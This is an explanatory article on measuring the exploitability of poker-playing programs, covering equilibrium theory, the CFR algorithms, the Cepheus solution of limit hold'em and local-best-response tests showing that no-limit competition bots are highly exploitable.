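# Exploitability of neural poker agents with and without real-time subgame solving

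## Poker, equilibrium and exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a strategy for a two-player game loses, on average, to an opponent who knows the strategy and plays perfectly against it. Researchers use it to compare computer poker programs. Some programs work out a complete strategy before the match and look up each action in it. Others recompute part of their strategy at each decision, which is called search or subgame solving. It is difficult to determine whether the extra computation makes a program harder to beat, and by how much, partly because exploitability cannot be calculated exactly in the largest games, though it is easy to calculate in small ones.

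### The game

Most of the research concerns heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. The players play a long series of separate deals, called hands. Each hand opens with two forced bets, called blinds. The dealer pays the small blind, and the opponent pays the big blind, which is double that amount. Each player then receives two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. Three public cards go face up on the table (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each stage. If neither player has given up by the end, both show their cards, and the pot goes to whoever can make the better five-card combination from their own two cards and the five public ones.

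On each turn, a player can fold, call or raise. Folding gives up the hand and all the chips already in the pot, calling matches the opponent's last bet, and raising increases it. Calling when there is nothing to match is a check. In no-limit poker, a raise can be any whole number of chips from a minimum up to the player's entire stack. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which presents a program that beat professional players, describes the usual research format. The big blind is 100 chips, and each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, so that each hand is a fresh sample of the same game. The players swap the dealer's seat after each hand.

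The limit version of the game is far smaller than the no-limit version because all bets have a fixed size and there can be at most four in a round. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) calculated the exact number of decision points in both versions and the memory that a standard solving algorithm would need.

| Two-player game | Decision points | Decision points after merging equivalent suits | Memory to solve |
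|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit, $1–$2 blinds, $400 stacks | 1.4 × 10^48 | 6.0 × 10^46 | 2.4 × 10^24 yottabytes |
| No-limit, $50–$100 blinds, $20,000 stacks | 6.4 × 10^161 | 2.8 × 10^160 | 1.1 × 10^138 yottabytes |

Limit is usually said to have about 10^14 decision points, and no-limit more than 10^160. Both no-limit games in the table have stacks of 200 big blinds, so to a human player they are nearly the same game. The larger one allows bets in finer steps, which alone adds 113 orders of magnitude. Johanson doubted that a program gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000, so much of the game's size consists of near-duplicates. A program still needs some reply to every legal bet, because the opponent can choose any of them.

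### Strategies, ranges and equilibrium

A poker player sees only their own two private cards, the public cards and the betting so far, and many different deals fit that view. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable situations an information set. At the first decision of a hand, the opponent could hold any of the 1,225 pairs that the other 50 cards can form, so the information set covers 1,225 deals, and the player has to act the same way in all of them. The decision points in the table above are information sets.

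A strategy assigns a probability to each legal action at every information set. A player who bets only with strong cards is easy to play against, because the opponent can fold to every bet. Poker players usually have to randomize, whereas chess always has an optimal strategy that involves no chance.

Anyone who knows a player's strategy can work out the player's range, which is the probability of each private hand given the play so far. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, always bets the strong one, and bluffs with the weak one a third of the time. Bets with the strong hand are then three times as common as bets with the weak hand, so after a bet the range is three-quarters strong. The right reply to the bet depends on that fraction, which depends on how often the player bluffs, including in situations that did not arise this time. Unlike a chess position,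 a poker position therefore has no value until one specifies both players' ranges.

A best response is a strategy that wins the most against one particular opponent strategy. At least one best response always involves no randomness, because the game reduces to a one-player problem when the opponent's strategy is known and fixed. A best response may be a poor strategy in general, and *StratFormer* (2026) notes that it can become highly exploitable when the model of the opponent is wrong.

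A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two-player poker is zero-sum, meaning that one player's winnings are the other's losses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a value, which is the average amount a player in a given seat can guarantee against any opponent and that a perfect opponent can hold them to. An equilibrium strategy guarantees this value. One seat may be better than the other, but players alternate seats, so the two values cancel over a pair of hands. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in both seats therefore cannot lose on average to any opponent.

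An equilibrium strategy will not necessarily win much. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a doctoral thesis by one of DeepStack's developers, points out that it might not punish an opponent's mistakes at all. The equilibrium guarantee also depends on having only two players. With three or more, players who each pick their part of a different equilibrium can all do badly, and exploitability has traditionally been a two-player concept, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes.

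### Measuring exploitability

Let u₁ and u₂ stand for the two players' average winnings, σ₁ and σ₂ for their strategies, and b₂(σ₁) for player 2's best response to σ₁. If v₁ is the value of the game to player 1, the exploitability of σ₁ is the shortfall from that value against a perfect opponent:

ε₁(σ₁) = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂(σ₁))

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, and every other strategy has a positive one. The trouble with the formula is v₁, which nobody knows for a large poker game. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, avoid it by averaging over the two seats. Since v₁ and v₂ add up to zero, they drop out:

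ε(σ) = ½ [u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂) + u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁))]

In words, let a perfect opponent play against the agent from each seat in turn, and take the average of what the opponent wins.

A closely related measure, NashConv, adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

NashConv(σ) = [u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂) − u₁(σ)] + [u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) − u₂(σ)]

In a zero-sum game u₁(σ) and u₂(σ) cancel, and NashConv is exactly twice the exploitability. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library of games and algorithms, and *Student of Games* (2021) both divide NashConv by the number of players to get exploitability. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) calls the undivided sum "exploitability". Two papers can therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two for the same strategy, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which tried to reproduce earlier results, had to convert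 published numbers before comparing them. The halved figure is the one to compare with an ordinary win rate, because it is an amount per hand.

Poker researchers express both in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/h (some papers write mbb/g, for "per game"). Human players more often count big blinds per 100 hands, and 1 of these equals 10 mbb/h. Professionals regard 50 mbb/h as a sizable margin, according to Moravčík and colleagues. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 5 chips a hand.

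A player who folds every hand is a useful baseline for exploitability. This player loses the big blind (1,000 mbb) in one seat and the small blind (500 mbb) in the other, for an average of 750 mbb/h. No opponent can win more than that, because the player never puts in another chip. A program that plays its hands can lose more, because it has up to 200 big blinds at risk in each one. If its exploitability is above 750 mbb/h, it would lose less against its worst-case opponent by folding every hand.

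Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best response, and the conventional method visits every state of the game. This is quick in Leduc hold'em, a research game with a six-card deck and 936 information sets. A neural network needs one further step because it produces its action probabilities only when queried. *NashDreamer* (2026) queries the trained network at every information set to build a table of probabilities, then computes each player's best response to that table. The exact calculation became possible for limit hold'em in 2011 but is still infeasible for no-limit. Researchers instead compute lower bounds there with methods such as local best response, an opponent that takes little compute, has access to the agent's strategy and looks one action ahead.

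### What a match can hide

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a match between two programs can be a misleading test. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is zero.

A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, averages zero against the equilibrium player. Any strategy does, because a uniformly random opponent wins, loses and ties equally often against every move. But an opponent who always plays paper against the rock-heavy player wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. This is the best possible reply, since always playing rock breaks even and always playing scissors loses 0.25. The rock-heavy strategy therefore has an exploitability of 0.25, and a pair of players who both use it has a NashConv of 0.5.

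Winning is no better evidence of low exploitability than drawing. Against an opponent who plays scissors half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, the rock-heavy player wins about 0.06 per round, although both strategies have an exploitability of 0.25. It wins only because rock beats the move this opponent overplays.

Poker programs behave in the same way. Moravčík and colleagues mention two competition programs, Act1 and Slumbot, that were statistically indistinguishable when they played each other, although the lower bounds on their exploitability differed by hundreds of mbb/h. Johanson and colleagues found that limit strategies with better worst-case performance did not always do better in a tournament. Match results also depend on luck. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues state in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a limit player with a true advantage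 of 10 thousandths of a bet per hand needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

Exploitability measures only how a program does against its worst-case opponent. Schmid gives the example of a strong chess program that one clever line of play can defeat, which makes it as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Exploitability in poker is graded more finely than win or lose, but it still doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find, so a highly exploitable program may keep beating people who never discover its flaw.

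### How programs approach an equilibrium

Most strong poker strategies come from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. A program plays against itself over many passes, starting from random play. On each pass it calculates, for every action at an information set, how much more that action would have earned than its current mix of actions there. The running total is the regret for that action. On the next pass the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, a rule called regret matching. If the totals are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, it raises three-quarters of the time, calls a quarter of the time and never folds. If no total is positive, it picks at random. The method is called counterfactual because the program weights these earnings by the chance of the cards and of the opponent's actions, but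 treats the player as having tried to reach that point. With this weighting, the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so the program can reduce it by driving down each of those separately. Regret per pass then shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of passes.

The strategy from the final pass may still be a bad one. In rock-paper-scissors two such players can chase each other from rock to paper to scissors and back, and at any moment each is easy to beat. What approaches equilibrium is the average strategy over all the passes. To see why, write player 1's regret as the most that any one strategy could have earned per pass against everything player 2 did, minus what player 1 really earned. A strategy that stays the same earns as much against a sequence of opponent strategies as it does against their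 average. Player 1's regret is therefore the best-response value against player 2's average strategy, minus player 1's earnings. The same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed. Add the two regrets together and the earnings cancel, because the game is zero-sum, which leaves the two best-response values. Their sum is the NashConv of the average strategies. Exploitability is half of it, and falls to zero as the regrets do. (In a game with several decisions the average has to give each pass a weight, according to how likely the player was to reach the information set on that pass.)

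### Stored play and search

A program can do all of this before the match. It then stores the average strategy in a table, or trains a neural network to map each information set to action probabilities. During play it only looks up the probabilities in the table or evaluates the network. Such play is amortized, meaning that one large computation done in advance is reused for every later hand.

A program that uses search starts from the current situation in the game. It builds a tree of possible continuations, solves that smaller game, often with CFR, and acts on the result. One benefit Schmid lists is that search spends its time on the situation that came up, while a stored strategy has to cover every situation in advance, even though hardly any of them will ever occur.

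Exploitability can apply to programs both with and without search, though less obviously to those with search. DeepStack computes its strategy during play, but the computation is deterministic and always yields the same probabilities in the same situation. Moravčík and colleagues therefore treat the strategy as static, which means a perfect opponent could in principle know it in full. Other search programs may carry over information from earlier hands, so a single table may not describe how they play. Schmid extends worst-case loss to these programs by considering a series of games against an adversary. He warns that a program can take each of its actions from some equilibrium and still be exploitable if it switches between incompatible equilibria from one decision to the next.

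Programs that search during play also rely on stored knowledge. From the early rounds of a no-limit hand, the game tree is much too large to search to the end, so the program has to stop at some depth and estimate what each hand is worth from there. DeepStack gets these estimates from neural networks trained beforehand on millions of solved poker situations. Other programs follow a stored strategy in the early rounds and search only later in the hand. Stored play and search therefore differ only in how much of a decision the program works out on the spot. A searching program's low exploitability may be partly due to good stored values, and separating the two contributions requires an experiment that keeps the stored part the same and switches the search on and off.

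## Limit hold'em: a stored strategy with almost no exploitability

Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. It is small enough that researchers can calculate exploitability exactly and store a strategy for the entire game, so it is a good test of whether a program that only looks up its actions has to be exploitable. Research groups had been entering limit programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition since 2006, and the best entries kept beating older ones, but until 2011 no one knew how any of them would do against a perfect opponent.

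### Computing a perfect opponent

Johanson and colleagues estimated that the conventional method, which visits every state, would take ten years for limit hold'em, even at three billion states per second. (They assumed 9.17 × 10^17 states. Johanson later counted 3.16 × 10^17, which would take a little over three years.) Their faster method gives the same answer in 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

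The largest speedup comes from using a tree that contains only public events, meaning the bets and the public cards. The opponent cannot see the best responder's private cards, so the opponent's action probabilities are the same whichever hand the best responder holds. The conventional method looks them up again for every such hand. The faster method carries a list down the tree, giving the probability that the opponent would have reached the current point with each of up to 1,326 possible hands. At the end of a branch, it uses the list to calculate the value of every hand the best responder could hold, then passes those values back up. Where the best responder acts, it keeps the value of the best action for each hand separately. Where the opponent acts or a public card arrives, it adds the values from the branches. Johanson and colleagues estimated that this change alone made the calculation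 about 110 times faster.

They also found a quicker way to score a showdown. With five public cards on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every pair takes over a million steps. A hand's value depends only on how much of the opponent's range is weaker and how much is stronger, so the program can sort the hands by strength and adjust those two totals as it moves from one hand to the next. For example, if each player has put in 4 big blinds and a hand beats 60% of the range and loses to 35%, it is worth 4 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 1 big blind. The program also subtracts the opponent hands that would need a card the best responder already holds. Merging deals that differ only in their suits makes the public tree another 21.5 times smaller, and the remaining work splits at the flop into 24,570 pieces that separate processors can handle. All of these methods are exact apart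 from ordinary rounding.

### The first exact measurements

Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 competition. The least exploitable, a version of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, would lose 135 mbb/h to a perfect opponent, and the most exploitable would lose 422. By comparison, a player who always folds would lose 750 mbb/h, one who always calls would lose 1,163, and one who always raises would lose 3,698.

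The competition results barely reflected these differences. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, had an exploitability of 300 mbb/h, more than twice Hyperborean's. PULPO had an exploitability of 399 mbb/h but lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mbb/h. PULPO also won the 2010 event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field.

Programs that could beat professionals were highly exploitable too. Polaris, another Alberta program, narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008, as Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) recount in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. The 2008 version had five stored strategies and chose among them during play. Johanson and colleagues found that their exploitabilities ranged from 227 to 264 mbb/h, so a perfect opponent would have beaten any of them by more than four times what professionals consider a sizable margin. These figures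 are for each strategy separately, so they aren't strictly the worst-case loss for a program that switches between them. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win even 135 mbb/h, the exploitability of the best program, without knowing its complete strategy in advance.

### When a finer abstraction or more training makes things worse

The developers of these programs had solved an abstraction of limit hold'em, a smaller version of the game that groups similar hands into buckets and makes the program play every hand in a bucket alike. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a finer abstraction, with more buckets, does not always give a less exploitable strategy, even though it seemed natural that it would. They illustrated the reason with a small game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column,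 and the table gives the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose that in the simplified game the row player can choose only B and the column player only c. The row player's strategy is then B, which earns at least 5 against anything in the full game. If the row player may also choose A, the solution changes to A, which earns 8 against c, while B earns only 5. But in the full game the column player can answer A with d, and the row player gets nothing. The extra option allowed the row player to exploit a limitation that the column player doesn't have in the full game.

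Giving the simulated opponent more options can also weaken the row player's strategy. If the column player has only a and b, the row player can guarantee 7 by choosing B at least five-eighths of the time, and every such strategy earns at least 3.75 in the full game. If c is added, the solution is to choose B six-elevenths of the time. This guarantees about 6.4 in the simplified game, but only about 3.3 in the full game, where the opponent can also choose d.

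Waugh and colleagues found the same effects in Leduc hold'em, whose deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. The strategy's exploitability rose from 272 thousandths of a bet per hand when neither player could tell a jack from a queen to 360 when both could distinguish all three ranks. In a no-limit version of the game, adding a pot-sized bet to an abstraction that allowed only all-in bets also raised exploitability, from 238 to 373.

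A strategy's exploitability depends most on the opponent it trains against. A player with full information, trained against an opponent who could not tell a queen from a king, had an exploitability of 346, compared with 219 for a player who trained against an unrestricted opponent but could not see their own card until the public card arrived. Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's abstraction never increases exploitability if the simulated opponent is unrestricted. Solving the game then finds the available strategy with the best worst case in the real game, and adding more strategies cannot worsen that result.

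Johanson and colleagues found that refining abstractions caused less trouble in limit hold'em than results from Leduc had suggested. They tried four ways of grouping hands, and with each one, larger abstractions consistently gave less exploitable strategies. But as training went on, exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even as the strategy kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the abstract game. They called this overfitting, because a statistical model can likewise keep fitting its training data better while its predictions on new data get worse.

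Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, measured how much of the exploitability came from the simulated opponent. Their algorithm, CFR-BR, restricts the program's strategy to an abstraction but lets the opponent distinguish every hand. Storing such an opponent's strategy during training would take 140 terabytes, so CFR-BR samples some public cards, computes the opponent's best response for the rest of that hand, uses it to update the program's strategy, and then discards it. In one configuration, the opponent needs only about one gigabyte. The table compares CFR with CFR-BR in two abstractions of 57 million information sets each.

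| Abstraction | CFR, lowest point | CFR, after longer training | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets, remembering earlier rounds | 277 mbb/h | 305 mbb/h | 93 mbb/h |
| 9,000 buckets, forgetting some earlier information | 241 mbb/h | 289 mbb/h | 61 mbb/h |

More than two-thirds of the exploitability after longer CFR training was therefore avoidable without storing a larger strategy. With two buckets, CFR-BR produced a strategy that fits on a floppy disk and has an exploitability of 218 mbb/h, lower than any of the five strategies in the 2008 Polaris. But CFR-BR strategies lost to ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions by roughly 17 to 26 mbb/h, so someone choosing between them by match results would have picked the more exploitable ones.

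### Cepheus

The surest way to avoid these problems is to solve the game without an abstraction. Bowling, Burch and colleagues did this for limit hold'em and announced it in January 2015 in the original version of *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Their program, Cepheus, stores a strategy for all 1.38 × 10^13 information sets that remain after merging equivalent suits. That is several hundred times as many as in the largest game with hidden information solved before.

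Cepheus uses a variant of CFR called CFR+. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, list four differences. CFR+ goes through the whole game on every pass, while many versions of CFR look only at a sample. It updates the two players in turn, not simultaneously, and its average strategy gives more weight to later passes. The most important difference is that it resets any negative regret total to zero:

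Qₜ(a) = max(Qₜ₋₁(a) + ΔRₜ(a), 0)

Here Qₜ(a) is the stored total for action a after pass t, and ΔRₜ(a) is the regret that the latest pass adds. In the earlier example, the player's regrets are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding. If folding is better by 1 on the next pass and the other totals stay the same, ordinary CFR raises the total for folding to −1 and still never folds. CFR+ would already have reset the −2 to 0, so its total rises to 1 and it starts folding a fifth of the time. Tammelin and colleagues proved that CFR+ has the same guaranteed rate of convergence as CFR, though it is much faster in practice.

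Storage was the other obstacle, because the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. Bowling and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers and sorted similar hands next to each other, so that a program could predict each value from earlier ones and store only the error. The compressed regrets took up less than a thirteenth of the 262 terabytes. The team divided the game into 110,565 parts and spread them over a cluster with 4,800 processor cores. The computation ran for 68.5 days, completing 1,579 passes of about an hour each, and used 900 core-years and 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

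The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h. It comes from the final pass, not from the average over all passes. CFR's usual guarantee applies only to the average, but Bowling and colleagues did not need it because they measured the exploitability of both strategies exactly. The average was more exploitable, so they discarded it. The calculation also showed that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h. The width of this range, 2 mbb/h, is the NashConv, or twice the exploitability.

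Bowling and colleagues describe the game as "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy that guarantees its value from the starting position, using reasonable resources. "Essentially" allows for a small error, which they judged by what a person could detect in a lifetime. Imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, a total of about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone could still account for an average win of this size at the usual 95% confidence level:

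1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

This is just over 1 mbb/h, and Cepheus's exploitability is below it. On average the perfect opponent would finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but the standard deviation over that many hands is about 39,000, so the opponent would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing the lifetime behind.

Cepheus also let researchers compare exploitability with match results against a nearly optimal opponent. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play two million hands against each of these earlier programs.

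| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did but was far more exploitable. Its developers had solved a very fine abstraction in separate fragments, which gives no worst-case guarantee. An ordinary match would not have revealed the problem, because even after 100,000 hands the margin of error is 31 mbb/h, larger than every loss in the table.

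Human visitors to the Cepheus website lost more heavily, by an average of 170 mbb/h over 3.6 million hands. Among those who had played at least 500 hands, the best fifth still lost 87 mbb/h, though that group may not have included any strong professionals.

Cepheus does no search during play, so search is not necessary for low exploitability. But it has an entry for every situation that can arise, so it never treats two different hands as the same or approximates a response to an unfamiliar bet. Its result is not evidence that a stored strategy will do equally well when it covers only part of the game, or when a neural network has to generalize from the situations it trained on.

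### Why no-limit hold'em has no such table

The size of a strategy table depends on the number of actions available across all information sets. Limit hold'em has 3.6 × 10^13 such actions after merging equivalent suits, so Cepheus's 10.9 terabytes is roughly a third of a byte per action. By Johanson's count, the usual research version of no-limit has 8.3 × 10^160. At the same rate, its table would take up about 3 × 10^160 bytes, or 3 × 10^80 bytes for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If computing time grew in proportion, Cepheus's 900 core-years would become 2 × 10^150 core-years.

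Even with coarser bet sizes, the table would be too large to store. The version with $1–$2 blinds and $400 stacks has 1.8 × 10^47 actions and would need about 6 × 10^34 terabytes. A no-limit program's table therefore has to leave out most of the game, and the program must either accept the problems of abstraction or find another way to choose actions in the missing situations.

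## Bots that play a precomputed strategy for a simplified game

Developers can solve a much smaller version of no-limit poker before a match and have their program use that solution in the full game, so it doesn't need a table for the whole game. According to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016), the most successful no-limit entries in the Annual Computer Poker Competition all worked this way. Before that paper, developers could compare such programs only by playing them against each other, and the best ones looked very close in strength. In the 2016 competition, Baby Tartanian8 from Carnegie Mellon University came first. Slumbot lost to it by 12 mbb/h, and third-placed Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17 mbb/h. The matches between these three were all decided by less than 24 mbb/h.

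### Shrinking the game and translating back

Eric Jackson wrote Slumbot, and Unfold Poker developed Act1. The University of Alberta entered both limit and no-limit versions of Hyperborean. Each program's developers simplified the cards and the bets separately.

The card abstraction groups hands by their strength and by their potential to improve when more public cards arrive. Potential matters because, on the flop, a low pair and four cards to a flush may be equally likely to win but call for different play later. The bet abstraction allows only a handful of bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. A common minimal set of actions is fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in, abbreviated FCPA. The developers then solve the small game with a variant of CFR and store the result.

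During a match, the program finds the group that contains its real hand and the stored betting sequence most similar to the real one, then looks up the action probabilities for that group and sequence. Some programs adjust these probabilities before acting. Baby Tartanian8, for example, used purification, which replaces a mixture of actions with the single most likely one. Purification allowed the program to meet the competition's disk space limit, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to make the program highly exploitable.

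When the opponent bets a size that is missing from the small game, the program has to match it to a stored bet, a step called translation. Hard translation always picks the stored bet most similar to the real one. Soft translation picks at random between nearby stored bets, with probabilities that depend on how close each is to the real bet.

Either way, the program responds to a bet that the opponent did not make. Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot on the river, and the smallest bet in the simplified game is also 10. A program that folds to this bet half the time gives a bluffer no profit, because the bluffer wins 10 as often as they lose 10. If the opponent bets 7 instead, hard translation treats the bet as 10. The program still folds half the time, so a bluff with the worst possible hand earns an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 7 = 1.5 chips. To remove the profit, the program would have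 to fold no more than 7/17 of the time, or about 41%. On an earlier round, the error would also affect later play, because after a call the stored strategy would continue as if the pot held 30 chips when it held 24.

More bet sizes would reduce these errors, but each one adds branches wherever a player can bet, and the program has to fit in memory. Developers have to trade detail in the bets against detail in the cards. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, write that poker programs first handled unfamiliar bets by interpolating between the closest stored situations, and later by subgame solving.

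### Local best response

To test these programs, Lisý and Bowling designed local best response (LBR), which can query a program's strategy but has no access to its cards. LBR chooses each action in three stages.

It first works out the program's range. At the start of a hand, every pair of private cards that does not conflict with LBR's own is equally likely. Whenever the program acts, LBR asks the stored strategy how likely that action would have been with each possible hand, and updates the range by Bayes' rule:

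π(h) ← π(h) · σ(s, h, a), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Here π(h) is the probability that the program holds hand h, and σ(s, h, a) is the probability that it takes action a with that hand in public situation s. The range covers at most 1,326 hands, so LBR can store it exactly, without grouping cards.

LBR then calculates its chance of winning a showdown against this range by dealing out every possible combination of the remaining public cards. Finally, it compares its actions one step ahead. It takes into account that the program may fold immediately to a bet, but otherwise assumes that both players check or call until the end of the hand. Folding counts as zero, because the chips already in the pot are gone. The other actions are worth

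U(call) = w·P − (1 − w)·c

U(bet a) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + a) − (1 − w′)·(c + a)]

where P is the pot, c is the amount LBR must add to call, a is the size of its bet or raise, and f is the probability that the program folds to it. The chance of winning is w against the whole range and w′ against the hands that would not fold. LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

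Suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and LBR is considering a bet of 10. The program would fold 40% of the time, and LBR would win 45% of showdowns, both overall and after a call.

U(check) = 0.45 × 10 = 4.5

U(bet) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 4 + 2.1 = 6.1

LBR bets even though it would lose most showdowns, because it profits when the program folds. If the program never folded, the bet would be worth only 3.5. Betting becomes better than checking once the program folds more than about 15% of the time. Usually w′ is lower than w, because the program folds its weaker hands. At the same 40% fold rate, LBR would check if its chance of winning after a call were below about 36%.

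The estimate of exploitability is LBR's average winnings over many ordinary hands, with the seats alternating. LBR's predictions may be poor, since players rarely just check and call to the end of a real hand, but the estimate is still valid. LBR plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than a perfect opponent would. Its true win rate is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and the measured rate differs from it only by sampling error. A longer lookahead or a better guess about future play could raise this lower bound.

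The test takes fairly little computation. If LBR considers n bet sizes, playing a hand takes at most 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as normal, because LBR queries every hand the program could hold after each bet. A program that solves the end of the game during play gets the probabilities for all its hands from one computation, so the factor is about n + 1. Researchers can therefore apply the same measure to programs with and without search, and DeepStack's developers later did so.

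### Exploitability of the competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean and the 2016 versions of Slumbot and Act1. They also tested Full Cards, a huge stored strategy that distinguishes every hand but includes only the four FCPA actions. Full Cards plays with stacks of 100 big blinds, and the others with 200. Each result below is an average over 50,000 deals, each played once from each seat. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

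The settings control which actions LBR may consider and in which rounds. With "rounds 3–4", it only checks or calls before the turn. "Own bets" means the bet sizes in the program's simplified game. Lisý and Bowling did not know these sizes for Slumbot and Act1. "56 bets" means all-in plus 55 sizes from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, each 15% larger than the last.

| LBR's actions (mbb/h) | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
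|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call; rounds 1–4 | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 | −424 ± 37 |
| Fold, call; rounds 3–4 | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 | −819 ± 52 |
| FCPA; rounds 3–4 | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 | −536 ± 87 |
| Own bets; rounds 3–4 | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | not tested | not tested | −536 ± 87 |
| 56 bets; rounds 1–4 | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 | 1,607 ± 76 |
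| 56 bets; rounds 3–4 | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 | 2,403 ± 87 |

Each of the four competition programs loses more than 3,180 mbb/h under at least one setting, which is more than four times the 750 mbb/h a player would lose by folding every hand. The programs even lose to a version of LBR that never bets or raises. Slumbot loses 522 mbb/h to this version, about ten times the margin that professionals consider sizable.

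The competition results had not shown this. Act1 finished behind Slumbot, but LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot in every setting except the one with 56 bets from the first round. This does not prove that Act1 is less exploitable. LBR gives only a lower bound on each bot's exploitability and may have missed more of Act1's weaknesses, so the gap between the two results does not measure the real difference.

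### Cards or bets

Hyperborean's results show how exploitable its card abstraction makes it. When LBR uses only the program's own bet sizes, the betting stays inside the simplified game and Hyperborean never has to translate a bet, yet LBR still wins over 4,700 mbb/h from both versions. Lisý and Bowling attribute all of this to errors in the card abstraction, since such programs had generally come close to equilibrium within their simplified games. Giving LBR 56 bet sizes adds about 320 mbb/h against the 2013 version and nothing against the 2014 version. The unfamiliar bets mattered more for Act1, against which LBR's winnings rose from 2,597 mbb/h with the four FCPA actions to 3,302 mbb/h with all 56 sizes.

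Full Cards has no card abstraction, and LBR loses 536 mbb/h to it when both use the same four actions. Lisý and Bowling also computed an exact best response for this restricted game, which wins 90 mbb/h against Full Cards. A stored strategy can therefore be hard to exploit in a no-limit game if it has an entry for every hand and the opponent makes only bets that the strategy includes.

An opponent can make bets that the simplified game leaves out. With 56 bet sizes on the last two rounds and hard translation, LBR wins 2,403 mbb/h from Full Cards. It still wins 1,849 with only fold, call, the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. Soft translation reduces the loss from 2,403 to about 1,981 ± 224, which is still far worse than always folding. Nearly all of this loss comes from the omitted bets, because an opponent limited to the simplified game's four actions could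 win at most 90.

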